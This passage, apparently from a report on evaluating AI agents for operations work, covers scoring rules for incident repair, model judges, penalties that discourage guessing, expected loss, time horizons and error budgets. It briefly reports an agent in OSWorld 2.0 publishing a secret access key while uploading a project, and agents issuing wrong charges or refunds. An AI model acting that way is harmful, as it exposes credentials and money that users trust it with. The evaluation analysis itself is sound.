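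The formula strongly rewards finishing. On an eight-point task, each of the first seven points adds about 0.06 to the score and the eighth adds 0.56. This also makes the average score hard to interpret, because it matches neither the share of tasks finished nor the share of points earned. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the published results, finished 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%. These figures imply that it earned about 48% of the available points overall and about 26% on the tasks it failed to finish.

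### A weighted score for Kubernetes repairs

*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) introduces a weighted score for agents that repair live systems. The software injects a fault into a Kubernetes cluster, lets an agent investigate and make changes, and then checks the state of the cluster. An agent earns 0.20 for detecting the fault, 0.30 for diagnosing it, 0.30 for fixing it and 0.20 for causing no regression (new damage elsewhere).

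The agent chooses a category of cause from a list of about 24, and the software scores the diagnosis by comparing that choice with the correct category. A related category counts as a near-miss and earns 35% of the marks for diagnosis, or 0.105. Odmark and colleagues added this rule because some categories describe a cause and others its effect. An agent might explain the mechanism correctly in writing but choose "CPU throttling" when the answer is "misconfigured resource limit". Without the rule, about 17% of correctly reasoned runs scored zero for diagnosis.

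The table applies the published weights to five cases and adds a veto on regressions, which the original scorer does not have.

| What the agent does | Detected | Diagnosed | Fixed | No regression | Total | Total with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses and fixes the fault, no harm | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Diagnoses and fixes the fault, causes a regression | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
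| Near-miss diagnosis, no fix, no harm | 0.20 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| Offers a bare hypothesis, then takes no action | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A bare hypothesis earns 0.40 only if it identifies the fault, because the rules otherwise give no marks for detection. An agent that gives a wrong hypothesis and then stops gets 0.20, the same as an agent that does nothing. An agent with a correct hypothesis would earn 0.70 instead if it also submitted a correct category, even if it never touched the cluster.

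The published weights do not fully describe the scorer. Odmark and colleagues report one scenario in which all 40 runs with the agent's memory switched on scored exactly 0.91, a total that no combination of the marks above produces. They also mention a "retrieval credit" for agents that consult past incidents. This credit is missing from their list of weights and may account for the difference.

Small differences between scores can also be noise. Repeated runs of a single scenario typically varied with a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.16. In a scenario about CPU limits, access to past incidents seemed to raise the score by 0.17 after three runs with access and three without. After 20 runs of each kind, the gain was 0.09, and after 40, the score was 0.03 lower with access. If a team tries an agent on three incidents and its average rises from 0.6 to 0.7, that is therefore very weak evidence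 that the agent has improved.

### What a veto changes

Odmark and colleagues write that an agent should not get full credit if it solves an incident by causing a regression. Their score deducts 0.20 for the regression, but the agent still gets 0.80, while an agent that nearly identified the cause and did no damage gets 0.505. If a team also adopted the 60% pass mark from *AgencyBench*, the first agent would pass and the second would fail. Applying the veto ranks the second agent above the first.

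Changing the weights would not solve the problem. An agent that causes a regression but does everything else right scores 1 minus the weight on harm, while an idle agent scores that weight. The harmful agent ranks lower only if the weight on harm is above 0.5, but then the idle agent gets more than half marks. A veto avoids this because it takes marks from harmful agents without giving any to idle ones.

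*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, sets an attempt's score to zero if it fails any mandatory requirement. In one of the benchmark's settings, Gemini fully passed 77 of 200 attempts (38.5%) and had a mean score of 0.513. The other 123 attempts therefore averaged about 0.21, so partial credit added little. The 200 attempts consist of eight at each of only 25 tasks, and the 95% interval for the mean is 0.363 to 0.662.

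Commercial tools use the same idea for smaller checks. ServiceNow's *Agentic evaluation run results* (2026), which documents how agents on its business software platform are scored, describes three tests of each tool call: whether the agent supplied all the required inputs, with the right values, and in the right format. A call that fails any of these tests scores zero. No such rule applies to the agent as a whole. By default, ServiceNow labels an agent "Excellent" if at least 90% of its recorded tasks succeed, and advises the customer to proceed with confidence. An agent that completes 92% of its tasks and deletes a customer's records in the other 8% would get that label.

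*OSWorld 2.0* checks for harm separately on some of its tasks. In one task, an agent uploaded a software project as instructed but also published a secret access key stored in one of the files. Recording the leak separately lets readers see it, but the agent can still receive a high task score unless the scoring includes a veto for such harm.

A veto needs a clear definition of harm, and a strict definition can score an agent that repairs the fault below one that does nothing. The Kubernetes software monitors each change and automatically reverses it if the service gets worse. An agent might make a bad change, have it reversed within seconds, and then repair the fault properly. If the brief damage met the scenario's definition of a regression, the veto would give this agent zero, while the idle agent would get 0.20. A team could stop rewarding idleness by giving the "no regression" marks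 only to agents that acted. Whether a few seconds of damage should trigger a veto depends on how severe the harm is.

### Two headlines from one benchmark

*OSWorld 2.0* shows how much the choice of scoring rule affects a published result. It contains 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and tasks have 27 checkpoints on average. The completion rate counts only tasks on which the agent passed every checkpoint, while the partial score averages the checkpoint marks over all tasks. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

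| Agent | Tasks completed | Partial score | Average marks on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

Opus 4.7 completed more tasks than GPT-5.5 but had a slightly lower partial score. One likely reason is that Opus 4.7 scored zero more often. In a separate analysis of one run per model, it did so on 31% of tasks, compared with 19% for GPT-5.5.

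The two percentages cannot be compared, because one counts tasks and the other averages marks. A partial score of 50% could come from an agent that finishes half of its tasks and fails the rest completely, or from one that does half of every task and finishes none. The first agent leaves a person half the tasks to do, while the second leaves a person to finish every task. The remaining half of each task may be the hard part, so a score of 50% does not mean that the agent does half the work. No agent in the analysis completed any task expected to take a person more than 163 minutes, although partial scores on long tasks stayed high.

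The choice between partial score and completion rate also affects which agent seems worth buying. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task and GPT-5.5 about $26. Paying nearly three times as much looks like a poor bargain for five more points of partial score, but it may be a good one for a completion rate more than 1.5 times as high. Newer models have since replaced all three models, but the same problem arises with any pair of agents whose failures are spread differently.

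Missing outputs can also change the headline score. Odmark and colleagues exclude a run if their own test software failed, since the agent never had a fair chance. *AgentTime* (2026), which runs agents on a large set of benchmarks, assigns a score of zero to 56 runs that left nothing to grade, including some whose output was lost when the run ended. Excluding every empty run would inflate the scores of agents that crash, while counting them all as zero may penalize an agent for a fault in the test. Testers should therefore report how many runs were empty and how they handled them when they publish a score.

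### Scoring written advice automatically

Software can check whether a cluster is healthy, but scoring a written recommendation is harder. In *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response*, Drammeh (2025) used simple text measures instead of human graders. The study compared a single call to a small language model with three calls in sequence, for diagnosis, planning and risk. Every trial used the same invented incident, in which a sign-in service (auth-service) began failing after an upgrade to version 2.4.0.

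The score is 0.40 × validity + 0.30 × specificity + 0.30 × correctness. Advice is valid unless it is impossible, contradictory or malformed. It gets full marks for specificity if it contains a pattern such as a version number or command name. Correctness depends on how many words the advice shares with a nine-word model answer, "rollback auth-service deployment to v2.3.0 verify database connection pool". For example, sharing 30–49% of the words earns 0.50, and sharing less than 10% earns zero.

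These rules produce strange results. The table applies them to five pieces of invented advice.

| Advice | Specificity | Correctness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| rollback auth-service to v2.3.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 (4 of 9 words) | 0.85 |
| do not rollback auth-service to v2.3.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 (4 of 9 words) | 0.85 |
| rollback payment-service to v1.0.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 (2 of 9 words) | 0.775 |
| kubectl rollout undo deployment/auth-service | 1.0 | 0 (no words) | 0.70 |
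| investigate recent changes | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The second line advises the opposite of the first but gets the same score. The third would roll back a healthy service but scores higher than the fourth, the actual Kubernetes command for restoring the previous version of auth-service. At the bottom of the scale, Drammeh describes advice with almost no shared words as "unrelated or harmful", so useless and dangerous advice both score zero.

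Drammeh reports an average score of 0.403 for the single call and 0.692 for the three calls. All outputs in both groups were valid, so each started with 0.40, and the single call earned almost nothing beyond that. The result supports the claim that the three-call output contained more version numbers, commands and words from the model answer, but it doesn't show that the advice was better. In the prompts printed in the paper, version 2.3.0 appears only in the three-call condition, and including that number in an output raises both its specificity and correctness scores. Drammeh acknowledges that the score measures the form of the advice and not its meaning, and planned to compare it with expert ratings.

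In *GALA*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) put more human judgment into their scoring. Their system, GALA+, diagnoses faults and writes a report with recommended actions. They worked with engineers at a partner company to choose four qualities to score. A report should support its claims with evidence, recommend feasible actions, give specific names and numbers, and lead the reader logically from symptoms to cause. Eight experienced engineers and four language models then listed what a good report needs for each quality, and another model merged the lists into yes-or-no questions. Two model judges separately answer the questions for each report, using a reference report that engineers have checked. The share of "yes" answers becomes a score from 1 to 5.

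The checklist distinguishes reports that score almost the same on text similarity. On the TrainTicket application, GALA+ and a simpler rival scored 0.38 and 0.37 for similarity to the reference text, but one judge using the checklist gave them 4.4 and 2.1. Three engineers who graded 540 reports by hand also ranked GALA+ first on every quality.

Tian and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between the automatic and human scores. They calculated it from 20 pairs of numbers, apparently averages for whole systems, rather than from the 540 individual reports. This high correlation is good evidence that the checklist ranks systems as engineers do, but weaker evidence that it scores any single report correctly. The checklist also includes recommended actions, which GALA+ was designed to write. One of the two rival systems that the engineers graded doesn't produce any, so it was bound to score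 poorly on feasibility.

The judges also disagreed about evidence. For the same GALA+ reports on the OnlineBoutique application, one judge gave an average of 1.8 out of 5, the other gave 5.0, and the engineers gave 4.2. Tian and colleagues think the first judge required exact quotations from logs and measurements, while the second accepted paraphrases. Both judges ranked GALA+ first, so either could be used to choose between systems. But a company that set a minimum score of 4 for deployment would approve or reject the same agent depending on which judge it used.

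### Why free wrong answers reward guessing

None of the scoring rules so far deducts marks for a wrong diagnosis. The Kubernetes scorer gives zero for both a wrong category and a missing one, so an agent that abstains, admitting that the evidence does not support an answer, scores nothing. An agent with no idea of the cause should therefore always guess, because even a 5% chance of being right gives it a positive expected score.

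Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a penalty based on how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. An agent that has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × c

points if it answers. This is above zero only if p is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the team sets t equal to c ÷ (1 + c) and solves for c. The penalty is

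c = t ÷ (1 − t)

If the team wants answers only above 90% confidence, t is 0.9 and the penalty is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 points. An agent that is 95% sure has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. At exactly 90%, the expected score is zero, so answering and abstaining are equally good. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so the agent should abstain. If it gave ten such answers and got eight right, it would score 8 − 18 = −10 points, compared with 80% under ordinary scoring.

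For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and for t = 0.75 it is 3. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for t = 0.75, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to t = 2/3.) They recommend stating the threshold in the instructions, so that the model can answer only when a guess is worth the risk. The method assumes that the agent can estimate its own chance of being right, and they leave open whether current models can. If the checkout agent is 95% sure that the deployment is to blame, the penalty will not stop it from saying so. But the agent will lose 9 points if it is wrong, which makes overconfidence visible in the results.

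Partial credit can also discourage guessing if the team gives it to honest incomplete answers. Suppose a fully correct report earns 1 point, and one that gives the service and timeline but says the cause is unknown earns 0.4. If a report with a wrong cause earns nothing, guessing raises the agent's expected score only when the agent is more than 40% sure of the cause. But if the agent keeps the 0.4 for the service and timeline after naming a wrong cause, it again loses nothing by guessing. The shop's four-checkpoint score has this flaw, since the original checkout output earned 50% and would have earned the same if the agent had said it did not know the cause.

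### Calibrating a model judge

When software cannot check an answer directly, teams often use a language model as the judge. The judge also makes mistakes, so the team has to measure them, for example by testing it on answers whose quality is already known. *OSWorld 2.0* tested each judge prompt on correct results and on wrong results that look similar, and kept the prompt only if the judgments were consistently accurate. For the checkout incident, the same test would use a report blaming the expired credential and an equally confident one blaming the deployment, and a judge that passed both would be useless for this purpose. *OSWorld 2.0* also limits the effect of judging errors by having model judgments contribute only 11.5% of the total score.

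Another method is to compare the judge with human experts on a sample. For *AgencyBench*, four experts scored 50 tasks, and their agreement with the model judges reached a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This strong agreement applies only to those tasks and instructions. On a different question, the two model judges of GALA+ reports disagreed widely. A judge may also favour its own work. In *Bank-World*, a model called Sol came first on single-turn tasks when it was also the grader, which may reflect better work or a preference for its own style. Tian and colleagues reduce this risk by using judges that did not write the reports.

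Google runs such comparisons every night, testing its agents on recent incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe three grades of reference data. Simple automatic rules produce the bronze labels. Software also produces the silver labels, but Google measures their reliability against expert-verified cases and requires a minimum quality. Human experts verify the gold labels. In these tests, a model judge grades the agents' reasoning, investigation and tool use against gold examples, while ordinary software applies the exact-match rule to the final mitigation.

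Google needs the gold labels because errors in the lower-grade labels distort the results. Google distinguishes observed precision, the share of an agent's answers that match the available labels, from true precision, the share that are right. Suppose an agent is right in 90 of 100 incidents, but 10% of the bronze labels are wrong, independently of the agent's mistakes. The agent will match the label in only about 81 incidents and look worse than it is. Label errors can also make an agent look better than it is. If a bronze rule attributes every failure that soon follows a deployment to that deployment, the checkout agent's wrong diagnosis will be marked correct.

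A team can correct for a judge's errors by having experts check a sample of its verdicts. Suppose a judge passes 800 of 1,000 outputs. Experts review 100 of the passes and find 90 correct, then review 100 of the failures and find 20 correct. The best estimate of the agent's true success rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%, not the 80% that the judge reported. Experts have to review some of the failures too, or the estimate would miss the correct outputs that the judge rejected.

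Google chooses incidents for review by stratified sampling, dividing them into groups and drawing some from each. A random sample could include too few of the rare failures, on which a judge may be least reliable. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not publish the sample size or the error rates it revealed, so outsiders cannot tell how large the correction is. The gold labels may also contain errors, because many start as the system's own suggestions and a tired engineer may accept a plausible one without checking it.

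## How much error an operation can tolerate

A team can use a reliable score to see how often its agent is wrong, but whether that is too often depends on how much harm the mistakes do. The online shop might accept a clumsy sentence in one reply out of twelve, but not a refund to the wrong person in one out of a thousand.

### Expected loss

Error tolerance is the rate and severity of escaped errors, meaning mistakes that pass review and affect the operation, that an operation accepts for a given task. A team can combine rate and severity in one number, the expected loss, which is the average cost of an agent's mistakes over many outputs. For each type of error it multiplies three quantities, and then it adds up the results:

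expected loss = sum over error types of (frequency × chance of escaping review × cost)

The tolerance is then the largest expected loss the operation will accept in return for what the agent saves. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 replies drafted by the shop's customer service agent.

| Error | Number per 1,000 replies | Chance of escaping review | Cost of each escaped error | Expected loss |
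|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy wording | 80 | 90% | $1 | $72 |
| Wrong return period | 20 | 50% | $40 | $400 |
| Refund to the wrong account | 2 | 25% | $2,000 | $1,000 |

The total is $1,472, or about $1.47 per reply. Wrong refunds are 2% of the mistakes but 68% of the loss. Halving the number of clumsy sentences would save $36, while a check that caught half the wrong refunds would save $500, less the cost of the reviewers' time.

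Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it counts every error equally. Suppose one agent makes 100 errors per 1,000 outputs at $50 each, another makes 30 at $5,000 each, and reviewers catch none of them. The first agent is 90% accurate and the second is 97% accurate, but the first agent's errors cost $5,000 and the second's cost $150,000. If each output saves $20 of staff time, the first agent produces a net gain of $15,000 and the second a net loss of $130,000. The second agent would have to reduce its errors to one per 1,000 outputs to match the first.

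The cost of rare disasters is the hardest to estimate. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the severity of agents' failures is often heavy-tailed: most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. An error that occurs once in 10,000 outputs and costs $1 million adds $100 to the expected loss of every output, far more than everything in the table. Yet a trial of 1,000 outputs has a 90% chance of containing no such error. Even 30,000 outputs without one would show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000.

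A team therefore can't rely on its own records for these errors and has to consider the worst thing the agent's permissions allow. It may also want to limit any single loss, since a large company can absorb an occasional $1 million mistake that would put a small company out of business.

### Average success and repeated success

An agent's success rate also depends on how much has to go right in a row. If an investigation takes 20 steps that must all succeed, and each has a 98% chance of success, it succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98^20). The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs. An agent that reconciles the accounts correctly on 90% of nights has a 43% chance of eight correct nights in a row.

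Both calculations assume that the chance of success at each step or run doesn't depend on what happened before. The 20-step figure also assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake, though agents do repair some. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from the AI evaluation organisation METR, attributes much of the progress on long tasks to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. If the agent in the example repaired half of its failed steps, the effective success rate per step would be 99%, and about 82% of investigations would succeed.

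Errors can also cluster, which leaves fewer investigations with errors but more errors in each. At a 2% error rate, 1,000 investigations of 20 steps contain about 400 errors. If the errors are independent, they affect about 332 investigations. If they come in groups of four, because one misreading leads to three more errors, they affect only about 100.

Success on repeated runs depends heavily on the task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed on all six runs for fewer than 2% of tasks.

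When an agent always completes some tasks and always fails others, an operator who can tell the two groups apart can give the agent the first group and keep the second. Running the agent again, or asking a second copy to confirm the first copy's work, does little to help with the tasks it always fails.

### What the gap between METR's two horizons shows

METR measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task they can be expected to complete with a given probability, based on how long the task takes a human expert. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. The 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortened the horizon by a factor of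 at least five. The gap could be larger, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Many operations need a success rate above 80%. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. A curve through 50% success at 16 hours and 80% at 3.1 hours would give 90% success at about 70 minutes and 99% at about four minutes. METR doesn't publish a task length for 99% success. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

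Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason to distrust the four-minute figure. He reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the systems. A horizon within that range is therefore little help in deciding which tasks are safe to hand over.

The exact horizons also depend on how METR estimates human times. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that if these estimates were systematically off by as much as the people METR timed differed from each other, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 80% horizon for Mythos Preview could then be anywhere from about 80 minutes to seven hours. But both horizons would move together, so the large gap between them would remain.

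Agents succeed less often on real work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have success criteria that software can check. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's internal figures, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human intervention. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that benchmark trends greatly overstate what agents can do at work. The gap is real, but its size is uncertain because OpenAI used different tasks, models and a different test of success. OpenAI's measure excludes tasks where a researcher had to correct the agent even once, though the output may have been useful.

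For an operator, the variation between kinds of task at OpenAI matters more than the average success rate. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing software to run and serve models. A company that set one tolerance for all its agents' work would be too strict with the first kind of task or too lenient with the second.

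Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) reports newer METR measurements than the Mythos Preview figures. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. An agent's time horizon on tasks that software can check is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on tasks that need judgment, such as deciding whether an unusual incident justifies taking a service offline.

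### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

An agent that fails the same tenth of its tasks every time is easier to manage than one that fails a different tenth each day, though both are 90% accurate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of measures that distinguishes the two. The set has twelve measures covering four dimensions of reliability, which the researchers took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

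| Dimension | Measures | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions, take them in a similar order, and cost about the same | Outcomes vary between runs, and small models are often as consistent as large ones |
| Robustness | How well accuracy holds up after tool faults, changes in data formats, and rewording of the instructions | Most models cope with faults and new formats, but many are sensitive to rewording |
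| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them | Calibration has improved, while results for discrimination are mixed |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are | Recent models break fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds are the most common violation |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times, then again with five rewordings of the instructions. In other runs, the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20% or changed the format of the data.

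Their measure of outcome consistency for a task is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five. An agent that succeeds in four of five scores only 0.36. It may seem odd to give full marks for constant failure, but the measure deliberately leaves accuracy out, and a team can at least stop giving the agent a task that it always fails.

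Over two years, new models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action between runs but in a different order, which makes it harder to audit how they reach a result.

The safety score resembles expected loss. It is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of the overall average and treat it as a separate condition that an agent must meet, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time could still cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

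That is sensible, but the severity scale is too narrow for setting a tolerance. It weights a high-severity violation only four times as heavily as a low-severity one, so an agent with low-severity violations on 8% of tasks gets the same score, 0.98, as one with high-severity violations on 2%. In the shop's table, a wrong refund costs 2,000 times as much as a clumsy sentence. A team that adopts the formula should replace the weights with its own costs.

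The study is also limited because it used one agent design per benchmark, relied on a language model to judge violations, and included only 26 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues had removed 24 other airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them. Removing these tasks made the agents look better calibrated, since confident, correct answers had sometimes been marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. An operation could make the same mistake if it measures its agent against incident records that nobody has checked.

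Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent should be more reliable the more autonomy it has. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. Bilal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about network and cloud operations.

### Choosing which cases the agent handles

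An operation can reduce its losses with the same agent by letting it handle only the cases it is likely to get right. To do this, the team collects past cases with known answers and ranks them by the agent's confidence. It then calculates the error rate at each level of coverage, which is the share of cases the agent handles without passing them to a person. The table shows invented results for 1,000 security alerts.

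| Agent's confidence | Alerts | Errors | Coverage down to this row | Error rate among handled alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 400 | 4 (1%) | 40% | 1.0% |
| High | 300 | 12 (4%) | 70% | 2.3% |
| Medium | 200 | 30 (15%) | 90% | 5.1% |
| Low | 100 | 54 (54%) | 100% | 10.0% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives an error-coverage curve. Here the curve stays low at first and then rises steeply, because most of the errors are in the cases where the agent is least confident. If the agent's confidence did not predict its errors, the curve would be flat at 10%, and having the agent handle fewer cases would not reduce the error rate.

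A team that accepts an error rate of up to 3% would choose 70% coverage. It could also choose the coverage with the lowest total cost. Suppose an error costs $200, and a person can handle an alert correctly for $20. At 70% coverage, 16 errors and 300 alerts handled by people cost 16 × $200 + 300 × $20 = $9,200. The total is $11,200 at 90% coverage and $12,800 at 40%, so 70% is the cheapest of the three.

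When deciding whether the agent should handle more alerts, a team should compare the cost of a person with the expected loss on the next group of alerts, not with the average loss over all of them. At 90% coverage, the agent is wrong on 5.1% of the alerts it handles, and the average loss is about $10 per alert, which is less than the $20 a person costs. But the expected loss on each of the 200 medium-confidence alerts is $30, which is more than a person costs. The average is lower only because it includes 700 easier alerts.

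With these costs, the agent should handle an alert only if its chance of being wrong is below 10%. A team could therefore accept every answer the agent gives with more than 90% confidence. This rule requires good calibration, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If the agent reports 95% confidence on the medium group, where it is right 85% of the time, the team would accept its answers on all 200 of those alerts, adding $2,000 to the cost.

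The team can fix that problem by checking past results and raising the threshold, as long as the agent reports higher confidence on the easier groups. No threshold helps if the agent reports 95% confidence on every case. An agent that does this and is right on 95% of cases is perfectly calibrated, but it lacks discrimination, so its confidence scores are useless for sorting cases. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination by pairing each success with each failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence. A score of 50% is no better than chance.

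Each agent rated its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A vendor's claim that its agent is well calibrated therefore doesn't establish that a confidence threshold will work.

A threshold can also go out of date. The error-coverage curve describes one agent on one mix of cases, and a new model, a revised runbook or an unfamiliar kind of attack can change it. The shop's agent might have learned from its records that the deployment usually causes failures that occur shortly after it. It would then confidently blame the deployment for the failure that the expired credential caused.

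### Error budgets

A threshold limits the risk on each case, but a team also needs to notice when the total risk across cases gets too high. Site reliability engineers do this with an error budget. They start by deciding how much reliability is worth paying for. Google's *Embracing Risk* gives the example of a service that earns $1 million and could raise the share of requests it serves successfully from 99.9% to 99.99%. The improvement would bring in about $900 more, so it isn't worth making if it costs more than that.

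The team then sets a target, called a service level objective, and treats the gap between that target and 100% as a budget. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a service that receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks. A target of 99.9% gives it a budget of 1,000 failed requests.

While some of the budget remains, developers can release new versions. Once failures exceed it, the team stops all changes except urgent and security fixes until the service is back within its target. Even if the budget isn't exhausted, a single incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget requires the team to write a postmortem, a review of what went wrong, and commit to at least one top-priority fix.

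The budget settles a recurring dispute between developers, who want to release quickly, and reliability engineers, who want to avoid outages, because both can consult the same number from the monitoring system. But the rule can be too strict. Google Cloud (2018) points out that one major outage can use up a month's budget in a day, and that a month without releases may be unacceptable. It advises teams to at least slow releases drastically and use the time to work on the causes.

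A security team could adapt the idea by allowing its agent to wrongly close no more than 10 of every 5,000 alerts. If the agent exceeded that limit, the team could stop giving it new permissions, postpone changing its model, and require a person's approval before it closed certain alerts.

An agent's errors are harder to count than a web service's. A monitoring system records a failed request at once, but a wrongly closed alert looks like a correctly closed one until someone reopens it. If the team counts only the mistakes that come to light, it will seem to have more of its error budget left than it does. To estimate the real error rate, it has to check a random sample of closed alerts.

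An error budget is also hard to apply when there are few cases. Suppose a team has 40 incidents a month and wants its agent to be right on 95% of them, which gives a budget of two errors. An agent that is right exactly 95% of the time would still exceed the budget in about a third of months by chance, and one that is right only 90% of the time would stay within it in more than a fifth. The team therefore needs to measure over a longer period, perhaps a quarter or a year, and investigate individual errors in the meantime.

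Trivial and severe errors should not share one error budget. Google gives the example of a contacts app in which one kind of failure stops some profile pictures from loading and another shows a user's private contacts to someone else. If each failure counts as one error against a budget of 1,000, the team could expose private contacts 999 times and keep releasing new versions. Google says the second kind of failure could justify taking down the whole service while engineers fix it.

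Weighting each error by the harm it does is an improvement, but a team can still offset a severe error by making fewer minor ones. Separate budgets for each type of error prevent this. The shop could allow 80 clumsy replies per 1,000, ten escaped errors about return periods, and no refunds to the wrong account. Such a refund could still happen with a budget of zero, but the shop would suspend the agent's power to issue refunds after a single one.

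The same output may also need different error budgets for different readers. Google's Bigtable storage system served both live services that needed fast answers and analysts who cared more about processing a lot of data. Making the whole system fast and highly reliable would have been too expensive, so Google offered two levels of service, and the slower one cost as little as 10–50% as much as the faster one. An operations team could likewise show an agent's quick diagnosis to the on-call engineer but apply a much stricter standard before posting it on a public status page.

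### Does a 70% threshold apply to agents?

*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007), a widely cited research synthesis, suggests a minimum reliability of roughly 70% for diagnostic aids, such as alarms that warn an operator of a possible fault. It found that people working with a less reliable aid did worse than people working without one.

People often keep using a bad aid even though they could ignore it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on human factors, explains that people rely on an aid less as it becomes less reliable, but that below about 75% reliability they may still depend on it even when they would do better without it. The threshold therefore depends partly on how people behave, and it could change with the kind of aid.

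How much error an operation can tolerate also depends on what "reliability" means. A technical note from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, examined a tool that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. It found that the tool's accuracy could be very high or very low depending on the method of analysis. Rare events often cause such discrepancies. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sign-ins are attacks, and an agent flags nine of them along with 90 innocent ones. It has classified 91% of the sign-ins correctly and caught 90% of the attacks, both above the 70% threshold, but only 9% of its warnings are right.

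Root cause diagnosis also differs from an alarm in the number of possible answers. An alarm has two, so random guessing can be right half the time, whereas a failure can have dozens of possible causes. Meta's Diviner found the exact cause in only 45% of scored cases and a useful direction in 60%. The incidents in which engineers used Diviner were shorter, although both rates are below 70% and engineers would do better to switch it off if that threshold applied directly. This evidence is only observational, but it gives no sign that the agent made things worse.

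The earlier calculation for wrong leads gives a better test. In general, an agent saves time if its chance of being right is greater than

time lost to a wrong answer ÷ (time saved by a right answer + time lost to a wrong answer)

In the example with eight subsystems, a right lead saved 30 minutes, so this break-even point reaches 70% only if a wrong lead wastes 70 minutes.

The break-even point for agents that give reasons and evidence could be above or below 70%. An engineer who can see that the agent never looked up the credential's expiry date may reject a wrong diagnosis within a minute, which lowers the break-even point. But how much people depend on an aid also varies with how obvious its errors are, and a mistake in a fluent explanation may be much less obvious than a false alarm. If the explanation keeps an engineer pursuing a wrong diagnosis for an hour, the break-even point is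 about 67%, close to the old threshold.

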